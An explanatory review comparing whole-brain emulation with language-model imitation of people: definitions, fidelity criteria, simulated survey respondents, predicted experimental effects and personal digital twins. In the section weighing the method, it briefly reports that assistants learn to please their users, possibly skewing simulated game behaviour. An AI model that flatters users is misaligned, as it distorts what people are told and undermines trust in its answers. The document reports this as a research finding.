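# How faithful a simulated mind must be: whole-brain emulation and learned imitation in research

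## What it means to emulate a mind or to imitate one

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technology for reproducing a particular brain's workings in software. Researchers would scan the brain in fine detail, then use the scan to build and run a computer model that should behave essentially as the original did. Nobody has yet made such a model, called an emulation, of a human brain. Learned imitation, another way of modelling people, is already in daily use. A developer takes a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict which words come next, and trains it further on records of what people have written, said or chosen. The resulting model produces behaviour like that in the records, but its internal workings need not resemble a brain's.

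To illustrate the difference between emulation and imitation, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, imagine a language model trained on a woman's diary and a working emulation of her brain. An interviewer asks both about a childhood event she never wrote down. The language model has picked up her style and opinions, and it will most likely invent a plausible scene. The emulation contains whatever trace the event left in her brain, so it can retrieve the memory or report that it has none.

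This is because a diary records so little. Many different brains, with different childhoods, could have produced the same pages, so no amount of training on the pages can identify which brain did. The developer could train the language model to answer "I don't know", but it would then give that answer about events the woman remembers vividly. Questions that the diary does cover might not reveal a difference between the two models. The comparison is a thought experiment, since only the language model can be built today. It also makes the emulation seem a little more accurate than it would be, because people misremember their childhoods, and a faithful emulation of this woman would misremember hers in the same way.

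Zanichelli and colleagues call the language model a simulation. In their usage, a simulation produces the same outputs as its target from the same inputs and starting conditions, by any means. An emulation produces those outputs by running the same internal cause-and-effect dynamics as its target, at a chosen level of biophysical detail. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, compares language models to aeroplanes, which fly without copying a bird's feathers and muscles. Many scientists, however, use "simulation" for any computer model, including very realistic models of neurons, so readers can tell little about what a model contains from the word alone.

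### The definition in symbols

The distinction goes back to Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that grew out of a workshop in Oxford. They took the term from computer science, where an emulator lets one machine run another machine's programs by reproducing its low-level functions. Their strict definition starts from a system with a state x(t), meaning everything about the system at time t that bears on what it does next:

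x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

The update rule f takes the present state and the input I and gives the next state. The output function g turns the state into outward behaviour, O. A model has a state X(t) and rules of its own:

X(t+1) = F(I, X(t)), O(t) = G(X(t))

The model simulates the system if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the system if, in addition, F equals f up to a relabelling of states. A relabelling pairs every state of the model with exactly one state of the original, so that if the two start a step in paired states, they also end it in paired states. The outputs then agree because the inner workings agree, not because G was cleverly chosen.

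A turnstile, for example, rings a bell for every fourth visitor. Its state is a count from 0 to 3, f adds one and goes back to 0 after 3, and g rings the bell when the count returns to 0. A program that stores the count as two binary digits emulates the turnstile, because 00, 01, 10 and 11 are just other names for the four counts. Another program replays a list of last week's rings, at visitors 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 100. It matches the turnstile until visitor 104, when it misses a ring. If an attendant turns the counter back by one, a programmer can make the same change in the emulation, and its bell will ring one visitor late, as the real bell does. The programmer can't make that change in the replay, because the list contains no count. Scientists often use models to make interventions like this one.

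Even flawless behaviour would not prove that a model is an emulation. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026), a paper about which models could share a brain's consciousness, considers a lookup table that gives the right response to every possible history of inputs. The table would get the childhood memory and everything else right without any of the mechanism that produces a person's answers. The paper also rules out a film of a brain and a stored file of its wiring, since neither has any dynamics that could respond to a change.

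A strict one-to-one pairing of states is too demanding a standard for brain models. A model built from neurons ignores the positions of individual molecules, so a vast number of physical brain states correspond to a single state of the model. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) gives a more permissive definition, in which one system can emulate another after fine-grained states are grouped together, a step called coarse-graining. Computer emulators similarly reproduce the bits in memory and the operations on them but leave out the electrical behaviour of the chips. Whether the brain also has a level below which the details stop mattering is an open empirical question. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole-brain emulation would be infeasible if there were no such level.

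### Neurons, chaos and the noise standard

A brain works largely through neurons, cells that signal to one another electrically. A neuron fires a brief pulse, or spike, when its inputs push its voltage past a threshold. The spike travels to the synapses, junctions where the neuron typically releases chemicals that make the next cell more or less likely to fire. Experience alters these connections, a process called plasticity, and most neuroscientists think memories are stored largely in these changes. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons and an adult fruit fly about 140,000. *The brain, solved* (Gawrylewski) puts the human brain at more than 86 billion neurons, with some 100 trillion synapses between them. Complete connectomes exist only for small animals. *5 amazing visuals show how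 the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presents one that covers the brain and central nervous system of a male fly. The largest piece of human brain tissue that researchers have imaged finely enough to see synapses is about one cubic millimetre.

The strict definition requires a model that starts close to the brain's state to stay close, which is a problem if the brain is chaotic. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow until two histories that began almost identically have nothing in common. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, and they think it very plausible that the brain contains chaotic dynamics. If it does, neither a model nor a second, physically identical brain could follow a brain spike for spike for long.

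London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, recorded from the cortex of living rats and found that one extra spike in one neuron produced about 28 further spikes in the neurons it connects to. Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, could go further by using a detailed computer model of 31,346 rat neurons, which they could save and restart. They ran the model twice from the same saved state, changing only the random numbers that represented noise in the cells. Within 20 milliseconds, the voltages in the two runs differed by more than half as much as those in unrelated runs. With all the noise switched off, adding a single spike was enough to change the network's later activity.

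For this reason Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a less strict standard. A model is good enough if its errors are smaller than the brain's own noise, which would make it "practically indistinguishable from a possible evolution of the original system". The model is then compared with the whole range of things the brain might have done. If the woman and her emulation order different lunches on Tuesday, the difference doesn't count against the emulation, since she might have chosen another lunch herself if a few synapses had behaved differently. But the model is wrong if the emulation orders fish every day and she never eats it.

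To apply the standard, researchers must decide which features of brain activity carry information. London and colleagues conclude that the cortex probably relies mainly on firing rates. If so, a model could get the timing of individual spikes wrong without losing much information. But when Nolte and colleagues fed their model signals recorded from a rat's brain during whisker movements, some neurons fired at almost exactly the same moments in every run, despite the network's chaotic dynamics. A model that got those moments wrong would have errors larger than the noise, even if its average firing rates were right.

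Nobody can restart a living brain from a saved state, so experimenters have to estimate its noise from repeated trials, even though the animal's attention and arousal change between them. An error that is smaller than the noise at every instant can also do damage if it is always in the same direction. Random disturbances tend to average out, but a slight, constant bias in how synapses strengthen could turn the emulation into a different person over months, and a test lasting a few minutes would not reveal it.

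### The 2008 ladder

Sandberg and Bostrom also set out what success would look like, as a ladder of nine criteria.

| Level | Name | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at a given size, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution three-dimensional scan of the whole brain |
| 2 | Brain database | A link from every object in the scan to an object in the model |
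| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A running model with basic activity typical of the species, such as slow-wave sleep or wakefulness |
| 4 | Species-generic brain emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning typical of a human being |
| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity more like that of one particular brain than like any other's, with most of its memories and skills |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation, or "person emulation" | The ability to fill a social role, such as a job |
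| 6b | Mind emulation | Subjective experience of the kind the original brain would have had |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | A model that counts as a continuation of the original person |

The bottom three levels are stores of data, useful to neuroscience but not yet emulations. Level 5 is a weaker demand than it looks. The model only has to be more like the original person's brain than like anyone else's, so a poor copy can meet it. For an animal, the roadmap suggests testing whether someone familiar with the animal can recognise it in the emulation.

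A brain emulation models the states and dynamics of a brain at a fairly fine level of detail. A mind emulation is a brain emulation accurate enough to produce the effects of a mind, including experience. A person emulation is a mind emulation of one particular mind. Sandberg and Bostrom also use "person emulation" at level 6a for something different, a system that society accepts in a role. In the limiting case, people who know the original cannot tell whether the original or the emulation is answering them. This test measures only outward behaviour, so a learned imitation that answered a woman's letters well enough to fool her friends would come close to passing it without any model of her brain. Sandberg and Bostrom concentrate on levels 1 to 5 and say that it is not obvious how the top three levels relate to one another or to the levels below.

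### The 2025 scales

Zanichelli and colleagues rate models on eleven separate scales, four for what a model does and seven for how much of the brain it represents. A single scale would suggest that a model improves in every respect at once. Each of the eleven scales has four steps; the table gives the first, the last and one in between.

| Scale | Lowest step | A middle step | Highest step |
|---|---|---|---|
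| Behaviour | None | Simple feedback between neural systems | Complex behaviour |
| Personality | No traits | Scattered traits | A complete profile |
| Situations | No behaviour | Everything within the range of the data | Situations outside that range |
| Learning horizon | No learning | Days | Years |
| Connectivity | Random or artificial wiring | Statistical rules from biological studies | An accurate, complete connectome |
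| Neurons covered | A small circuit | The whole brain | The whole body |
| Cell types | One | Excitatory and inhibitory neurons | Diverse types, possibly including non-neuronal cells |
| Plasticity | None | Short-term changes | Growth and pruning of connections |
| Neuron model | No entry | Neurons as single points | Neurons in several compartments |
| Neuromodulation (chemical signals that alter how circuits respond) | None | One signalling system | Several systems with feedback |
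| Time resolution | None, or only "before" and "after" | Slower than spiking | Microseconds or faster |

A model can do very well on one group of scales and very badly on the other. The diary model might do well on personality and familiar situations, yet it is at the bottom of the connectivity scale. A model of the fruit fly brain from the University of California, Berkeley, which Schons describes, is nearly the reverse. It uses the real wiring of about 140,000 neurons and reproduces activity involved in feeding and grooming, but it cannot fly, court or learn. The diary model failed on the third output scale, which covers out-of-distribution situations, meaning those unlike the situations in the data behind a model. The unrecorded memory was one of them.

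The report derives a threshold, the "minimal brain emulation", from the scales for brain detail. On the report's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli and colleagues list its requirements: approximately all the neurons, an accurate connectome down to the synapses, a diversity of cell types, neurons modelled at least as points, and a time resolution fine enough to capture spikes. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University ran a model with as many neurons as a human brain, but it falls short of the minimum because they had extrapolated its wiring from a coarse MRI scan. The cutoff for a "whole brain" is a convention. The 2025 report set it at 90 per cent of neurons, and the website now sets it at 95 per cent of neurons across 95 per cent of the brain's volume. A model of a human brain could still omit more than four billion neurons under the newer definition.

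The requirements for a minimal emulation do not include plasticity or neuromodulation. A model could therefore qualify and still be unable to form a new memory, which might not matter in an experiment lasting seconds but would ruin one lasting a month. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, which Schons, who led the report, wrote under his own name, sets a stricter standard. It reserves "biologically faithful" for models that also have full plasticity, interacting chemical signals, multi-compartment neurons and a virtual body. No existing model meets that description. Meeting the minimal requirements also does not show that a model is accurate. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate quantity, the degree to which a model's predictions match biological measurements, and a minimal emulation could score poorly on it.

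### Fidelity in a stated respect

A single number cannot summarize how faithful a model is. *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) defines fidelity as the degree of correspondence between characteristics of the real person and those of the model, and argues that the model's purpose should determine which characteristics to test. The paper compares modeling a person to forecasting the weather. A forecaster can extrapolate from the temperature and rainfall of previous days or compute the movement of air masses. Both methods may predict tomorrow's weather equally well, but the physical model would probably cope better with unprecedented weather. Fidelity also differs from quality, since an emulation of a dyslexic person would be less faithful if it read fluently.

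A model is therefore faithful only in particular respects, and success in one guarantees little about the others. A model can predict a town's vote to the percentage point and be wrong about every voter, if its errors cancel out. Another can reproduce the firing of neurons in one voter's visual cortex without representing any of that voter's opinions. Which model is more faithful depends on what researchers want to find out, so they have to settle the research question before choosing a model.

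People want simulated minds for many purposes. Pollsters and social scientists want to predict how groups of people will answer a survey or act in an experiment, and some already use learned imitations as simulated participants. Others want a personal model, often called a digital twin, to stand in for one individual. Psychologists want to explain how people think. Neuroscientists want brain models on which to test the effects of an injury or a drug, and they can build them by copying the brain's wiring or by training a neural-activity model on brain recordings. More ambitious proposals include having a simulated person do research or make judgements on someone's behalf, and simulating whole societies and rerunning stretches of history. For each purpose, researchers also have to consider the cost of running the model and, for some models, the possibility that the model is conscious.

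## Predicting how groups of people will answer or act

A pollster measuring what share of adults approve of the president doesn't need to know how any particular person would answer, as long as the figures for the group are right. The same is true of a social scientist testing whether a message about climate change makes people more willing to support a carbon tax. Both can now put their questions to simulated participants instead of people.

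### Running a study with simulated participants

In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) gave the method its usual name, silicon sampling. They used GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, to re-create how Americans had voted in three presidential elections.

People who write on the internet are not a cross-section of the electorate, so a model trained on their text will not produce a representative set of voters by itself. Argyle and colleagues therefore took their population from the American National Election Studies, a large survey of American voters. For each person surveyed, they wrote a short first-person background giving the person's race, gender, age, ideology, party, churchgoing and interest in politics. The text ended with an unfinished sentence, "In 2016, I voted for", and GPT-3 calculated the probability of each possible next word.

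Researchers then usually draw an answer at random according to the model's probabilities and record it as the participant's reply. For the votes, Argyle and colleagues instead counted a Republican vote whenever the model gave the Republican a probability above one half. They then compared the simulated votes with those the real respondents had reported.

Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes a more elaborate version. Pew, an American polling organisation, made a simulated participant for each of several thousand people who had answered three of its surveys. Each profile contained the person's demographic details and 71 of their answers to an earlier survey, such as whether most people can be trusted. A second language model added a short commentary on the profile, as if by a social scientist. The simulated participants then took the survey one question at a time, in the same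 language and order as their human counterparts. Each prompt (the text a model receives) included their earlier answers. Pew calls these participants digital twins, but used them to estimate percentages for groups.

### Why the distribution of answers is enough

A poll result is an average over kinds of people. If B stands for a person's background and V for a vote, then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) P(B)

where the sum runs over all backgrounds. Suppose 60 per cent of a town's residents own their homes and 30 per cent of the owners support a new tax, while 70 per cent of the renters do. Support in the town is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 70 = 46 per cent. The census supplies the shares of owners and renters, so the model only has to supply the 30 and the 70. It can be wrong about which renters support the tax, because the poll never reports that. Argyle and colleagues accordingly did not expect their simulated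 participants to match real respondents one by one.

To predict how groups will answer or act, a model doesn't have to resemble a brain or even be right about individuals. How much of the distribution it has to get right depends on the question. For a headline figure, it only needs the right total. To compare Republicans with Democrats, it needs the right answers within each party, and to test whether churchgoers distrust scientists, it needs the right relationship between answers about churchgoing and answers about trust in scientists. For an experiment, it needs the right difference between people who saw a message and people who did not.

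### From GPT-3 to the 2026 polls

Argyle and colleagues got encouraging totals from GPT-3's simulated votes. The Republican share of the simulated two-party vote was 39.1 per cent in 2012 (against 40.4 among the survey's respondents), 43.2 in 2016 (against 47.7) and 47.2 in 2020 (against 41.2). The simulated and real votes matched for 85, 87 and 89 per cent of people in those years. GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it could have learned a great deal about the first two elections but nothing about the result of the third.

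The backgrounds made this task fairly easy because they included each person's party. Strong Democrats usually vote for Democrats, for example, and agreement among strong partisans was 97 per cent in all three years. Among people who leaned towards neither party, it was only 53 per cent in 2020, barely better than chance. Argyle and colleagues note that political scientists also find these voters especially hard to predict.

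In a harder test, the model received a respondent's answers to eleven questions and had to predict the twelfth. On average, its predictions were related to the other answers about as strongly as the respondents' real answers were. In another test, 2,873 people read lists of words describing Democrats or Republicans. They judged 61.7 per cent of the human lists and 61.2 per cent of GPT-3's to be human. The simulated part of that study cost $29.

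Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) tested a much newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, on a much wider range of questions. Across nearly 300 questions, the simulated percentages differed from the human ones by 12 points on average, and on about 28 per cent of questions they differed by more than 15 points. Pew started simulating its March and April surveys the day after the human answers came in, so those results could not have been in the model's training data.

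| What the survey measured | Real people (%) | Simulated participants (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who approve of Donald Trump's performance as president (April) | 34 | 46 |
| Adults who accept immigration officers covering their faces | 38 | 17 |
| Adults who have heard a lot about data centres | 25 | 3 |
| Adults who can pick out a right that the First Amendment guarantees | 52 | 98 |
| Republicans and Republican leaners with a favourable view of Israel | 58 | 95 |
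| Democrats and Democratic leaners who think billionaires are bad for the country | 45 | 86 |
| Hispanic adults at least somewhat likely to follow the football World Cup | 43 | 97 |

Outdated information seems to explain some of these errors. In Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026), simulated approval of Trump was 46 per cent in both January and April, while real approval fell from 37 to 34 per cent. Pew's human surveys had last shown approval as high as 46 per cent in February 2025, so the model's information seems to have been about a year old. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Pew had asked more than 120 of the questions in earlier years, and the average error on those was also 12 points, regardless of how much opinion had changed.

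The model's simulated participants were also too knowledgeable and too sure of themselves, even though Pew had told the model that a realistic participant might not know things. Pew Research Center's *How synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge* (2026) reports that simulated participants chose "not sure" on 4 per cent of the opinion questions that offered it, compared with 16 per cent for real people.

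### Too little variety

A model can match the overall split in public opinion while underestimating how many people hold the most extreme views, as happened with Pew's abortion question. Among real respondents, 60 per cent thought abortion should be legal in all or most cases, compared with 62 per cent of simulated ones. But 23 per cent of real respondents wanted it legal in all cases and 11 per cent wanted it illegal in all cases, compared with 13 and 0 per cent of simulated ones. If the four answers are numbered from 1 to 4, the real and simulated averages are almost identical, at 2.27 and 2.24, but the variance (the usual measure of spread) is only half as large in the simulated sample.

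According to Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), 47 per cent of the questions had at least one answer that no simulated participant chose. In the human surveys, every answer was chosen by at least one participant. No simulated participant reported sleeping four hours or less a night, and only 1 per cent reported having visited ten or more countries, compared with 13 per cent of real adults.

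Part of the cause is that developers turn a text predictor into an assistant by training it further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. The resulting model tends to settle on one answer. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model that had to choose between A and B picked A in all 200 separate attempts. When the researchers asked the same model to describe the distribution in a single reply, it correctly gave 70 per cent for A and 30 per cent for B.

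This tendency also produces stereotypes. If 60 per cent of one party and 40 per cent of an equally large party support a law, and every simulated participant gives the most common answer in their own party, the first party will support the law unanimously and the second will oppose it unanimously. Support in the whole population is still 50 per cent, so checking only the total would miss the error. Pew's errors partly fit this pattern. They averaged 12.4 points for all adults, but 13.6 for Democrats, 15.1 for Black adults and 16.1 for Republicans. The pattern does not fully explain the World Cup figure, because most Hispanic adults do not expect to follow the tournament. There, the model exaggerated a group difference so much that it got the majority answer wrong.

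One remedy is to ask the model for the percentages directly, which Pew acknowledges is generally more accurate. Pew chose to simulate individual participants because separately generated percentages need not add up across groups and researchers can't break them down further. Its model could therefore probably have achieved an error of less than 12 points. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes another remedy, in which the model replies in its own words and a second program works out which point on the scale the reply most resembles. The consultancy PyMC Labs developed this technique with the consumer-goods company Colgate-Palmolive. In 57 surveys about personal-care products, it ranked the products about 90 per cent as reliably as people do when they take the same survey twice. However, whether shoppers would buy a toothpaste is easier to predict than what they think of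 a war, and the technique can rank products well without producing accurate percentages. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared a quick method of sampling with a slower one, using OpenAI's GPT 5.4. The quick method was at least as good, but both differed meaningfully from the human samples.

### Sensitivity to the set-up

The model, the wording and the background facts a researcher chooses can each change the results of a simulated survey. Pew also put some of its questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which portrayed a public with more extreme opinions than Americans really have, while Claude Opus 4.6 portrayed one that was too moderate. *Answering the persona, not the person* cites a simulation of a large European survey in which adding only the name of each participant's country raised the median correlation between the simulated and real country averages from −0.03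 to 0.52. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that the order and labelling of the answer options can also affect the results.

Researchers can fool themselves through their choice of set-up. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four decisions: which model to use, how much randomness or reasoning to allow, how much demographic detail to include and how to present the answer scale. Three options for each would give 81 versions of the same study. A researcher could run them all at little cost and report only the one that gave the expected result. Fixing the set-up in advance would prevent this, but researchers still wouldn't know which version is closest to the truth.

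### Predicting the results of experiments

In a survey experiment, researchers show a message to a random half of the participants. The treatment effect is the difference between the two halves' average answers. In a simulated version, the model answers as the participants in both halves, and researchers calculate the difference in the same way.

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict 476 treatment effects from 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 105,165 participants in total. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, at least as good as that of human forecasters. Accuracy remained high on unpublished studies, which is good evidence that the model was not simply remembering published results.

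A correlation measures whether the larger predictions go with the larger effects, regardless of their absolute size. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1. The study appeared in *Nature* in July 2026. According to *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?*, in the German newspaper taz, GPT-4 similarly overstated the effects roughly twofold, an error that human forecasters also make. Doubling every effect leaves the order unchanged, so a campaign could still use such predictions to pick the best five of fifty messages for a real trial. But a government deciding whether a message is worth its cost needs to know the size of the effect. The predictions were also much less accurate for a set of 15 large studies that included field experiments, which observe what people do in ordinary life.

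In other tests, GPT-4 also did better on simple questions than on complicated ones. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts for one large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the actual effects at 0.89, against 0.87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. A replication of 154 psychology experiments, summarised in *The AI interviewer*, recovered 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions. Interactions are effects that depend on something else, as when a message persuades young people but annoys older ones.

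Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments in economics with 78 per cent accuracy, but were less accurate when the experiments concerned ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas. They took the experiments from well-known publications, so their models may have been trained on some of the results.

### Realistic answers, wrong effects

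Researchers often simulate experiments that haven't taken place, so they have no real effect to compare with. Instead, they check that the simulated answers look like real ones. Li and Ji (2026) tested whether this check works in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*. They used three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) to simulate a completed experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries had seen one of 11 climate messages or none. For comparison, they used ordinary regressions, which are statistical formulas fitted to human answers.

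| Method | Average error in a person's answer (points out of 100) | Average error in the treatment effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Regressions | 23.0 to 23.7 | 4.3 to 4.4 |
| Language models, basic prompt | 24.3 to 26.1 | 8.7 to 9.4 |
| Language models, with examples from similar people | 22.8 to 25.0 | Rose in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome |
| Language models, reasoning from a theory of values and norms | Mixed changes | 5.4 to 5.8 |

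With the basic prompt, the models predicted answers almost as well as the regressions, but their errors in predicting treatment effects were twice as large. Adding examples from similar people improved the predicted answers further but usually made the predicted effects less accurate. For environmental action, Claude's error in the effect rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A researcher who chose the prompt with the most realistic answers would have chosen the one with these examples. Accuracy on answers and accuracy on effects also diverged in two other experiments, covering 12 and 27 countries.

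A model can predict an effect well even if it predicts the answers themselves badly, and vice versa, because an effect is the difference between two average answers. Suppose a message moves people's average support from 60 to 63. A model that predicts 50 and 53 is ten points too low both times but gets the effect exactly right. A model that predicts 60 and 69 is closer both times, but its predicted effect is three times the true size.

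Li and Ji traced part of the cause to the link between beliefs and actions. Among real participants, the correlation between believing in climate change and taking environmental action was only 0.11. In GPT-4o-mini's answers, it was 0.39 with the basic prompt and 0.75 when the model reasoned from the theory. The model apparently predicted people's actions from their beliefs, as if people were consistent. When Li and Ji rewrote three of the messages to argue the opposite case, the predicted effects on attitudes generally shifted accordingly, but the predicted effects on action followed no clear pattern. The prompt that produced the strongest correlation also gave the smallest errors in the average effects, so predicting an effect well doesn't show that a model has the reasons right.

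### The case for the method and the case against

In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers can overcome these problems. Human data also have faults, since representative samples are expensive, many people refuse to take part, and those who do often give answers that make them look good. Researchers could also use simulations to explore policies that nobody can try on a real population. Anthis and colleagues note that most studies have used only a few of the available techniques. They recommend giving models more background on the people being simulated, such as transcripts of long interviews, and training the models further on social science data.

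Some evidence supports the second of these ideas. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On studies not included in the training, their best model's predictions were 36 per cent better aligned with the distributions of human responses. Other researchers used similar training to build Centaur, a model of how people choose in psychology experiments.

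Anthis and colleagues think researchers can use simulations with present models cautiously in pilot studies, where finding interesting possibilities matters more than avoiding false leads. They also describe problems that more varied answers would not fix. Assistants learn to please their users, which may be why GPT-4 tends to trust other players in economic games more than people do. Models can also match human results by nonhuman means, and may then fail in situations unlike those in their training data, where scientists have the most to learn.

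Critics worry about those situations. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) warns that models which reproduce an average person will neglect marginalised groups or stereotype them. The sociologist Josef Brüderl, quoted in taz, fears a degenerative process in which simulated findings are added to the data used for the next simulations. Pew concludes that simulated polls cannot replace rigorous surveys, mainly because the simulations' errors are so unpredictable. Its model somewhat overestimated how many people worry about the cost of healthcare and greatly underestimated how many worry about the price of electricity.

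The two sides disagree less about present models than about how far a successful test carries over to new uses. A pollster saves money only by skipping the human survey, but without human answers nobody can tell whether the simulation worked. The evidence so far suggests that accuracy does not carry over reliably from one topic to the next, so a few tests would not be enough. Pew's errors varied even among closely related questions, and Li and Ji's most realistic prompt usually made the effects worse. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) concludes that researchers have to establish accuracy separately for each procedure and each application. Hewitt and colleagues' results are good enough to make simulation useful for screening ideas before a human study, but not for stating what the public thinks.

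### Correcting the model with real answers

Researchers can also combine a large simulated sample with a small human one, using a method called prediction-powered inference. Suppose a pollster simulates every resident of a city, and 46 per cent of the simulated residents approve of the mayor. She then interviews 200 real residents, chosen at random. Of these, 35 per cent approve, while 48 per cent of their simulated counterparts do. The simulated figure is 13 points too high for the people she interviewed, so she subtracts 13 from 46 and reports 33 per cent.

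The simulated counterparts of the 200 residents she interviewed were two points more favourable to the mayor than the simulated city as a whole, which suggests that she happened to interview slightly too many of the mayor's supporters. The method corrects the 35 per cent from her interviews for this sampling error, and the model's 13-point bias cancels out.

*Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) gives the general formula. With N simulated people, n human answers y, and predictions f(x) for people with backgrounds x, the estimate is

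(1/N) Σ λf(xⱼ) + (1/n) Σ [yᵢ − λf(xᵢ)]

The weight λ sets how much the predictions count. Setting λ = 1 gives the pollster's calculation, and λ = 0 gives the plain average of the human answers. Full weight can make the estimate worse if the predictions are poor, so *PPI++* (2023) uses the data to choose the λ that makes the estimate as precise as possible. The result is never worse than using the human answers alone.

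The gain depends on r, the correlation across people between the predicted and real answers. When N is very large, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the second sum. Its variance is

(σᵧ² − 2λrσᵧσ_f + λ²σ_f²) / n

where σᵧ and σ_f are the spreads of the real and predicted answers. The best weight is λ = rσᵧ/σ_f, which leaves σᵧ²(1 − r²)/n. That is the variance of an ordinary survey of n/(1 − r²) people. For 200 interviews:

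| Correlation r | Effective sample, 200/(1 − r²) | Extra people gained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 208 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 267 | 67 |
| 0.8 | 556 | 356 |

At a correlation of 0.2, millions of simulated people thus add only as much precision as eight more real ones. If the pollster gave the simulated answers full weight, and the real and predicted answers were equally spread out, her estimate from 200 interviews would be only as precise as one from 125 interviews alone. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the same result as a rule of thumb: a model that explains half of the variation in people's answers roughly halves the number of people a study needs. In simulated tests, the formulas worked well except with fewer than about 20 human answers.

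With the correction, a constant bias in the pollster's model no longer matters, but the model now has to predict, at least partly, which people give which answers. A model that gets the overall distribution of answers exactly right but assigns them to residents at random has a correlation of zero and adds nothing. For a question that splits people about evenly, 89 per cent agreement, as GPT-3 achieved on votes in 2020, corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.78 and would add the equivalent of about 310 people to a sample of 200. The 53 per cent agreement among independents corresponds to about 0.06 and would add less than one.

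The human answers also have to be a random sample of the right population, taken at the right time. Pew's model overstated Trump's approval by 9 points in January 2026. A pollster who applied that same correction in April would have reported 37 per cent, when the true figure was 34. The model's error is also hard to measure precisely for small groups, since a sample of 200 might include only 20 Asian adults.

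In an experiment, the model's error may differ between the people who saw a message and those who did not, so researchers need human answers from both groups to correct it. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) work out when several such corrections make experiments more precise, and provide software that helps researchers divide a budget between recruiting people and generating predictions.

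## Standing in for one particular person

A model of one particular person has to answer as that person would, whereas a simulated poll can be accurate even if its participants give one another's answers. Market researchers want personal models so that they can predict a customer's answers to new questions without contacting the customer again. Some developers hope to build models that negotiate, work or even date on a person's behalf. All these uses require the model to capture how the person differs from other people.

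### Building a model and testing it

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, modelled 1,052 Americans. Each participant spent about two hours talking to an AI interviewer, which followed a script that sociologists had written for another project and added follow-up questions. It asked about the participant's life story and views on current issues such as policing. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. To question a simulated participant, the researchers gave a language model that person's whole transcript, the question and an instruction to imitate the person. They used the same language model for everyone and changed only the text it received.

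Survey answers can replace the interview. Developers can also fine-tune the language model by training it further on people's answers, which changes its internal settings.

To test a personal model, researchers need answers they didn't use to build it. Park and colleagues' participants answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and filled in a personality questionnaire. They also took part in five experiments and played five economic games for real money, including one in which they decided how much of a sum to share with a stranger. They repeated all of this two weeks later, because people don't always give the same answers twice.

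Suppose a woman answers 100 questions and, two weeks later, gives the same answer to 80 of them. If a model of her matches 68 of her original answers, its raw accuracy is 68 per cent and its normalised accuracy is 68/80, or 0.85. Dividing by her consistency allows for the answers she doesn't reproduce herself.

A model can score above 1, however. If the woman says yes to a question nine times out of ten, two of her answers will agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a model that always says yes will match her answer 90 per cent of the time. The division also makes poor models look better, since a model that matched only 40 of her answers by guessing would still score 0.5.

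In 2024, the interview-based models had a normalised accuracy of 0.85 on the General Social Survey, compared with 0.71 for models given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology. In a November 2026 revision, Park and colleagues repeated the test with a newer language model, Claude Opus 5.5, and removed 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions.

| What the model received | Survey answers matched (%) | Divided by the participants' own consistency |
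|---|---|---|
| Demographic details | 60.4 | 0.76 |
| Interview | 69.4 | 0.87 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8 | 0.92 |
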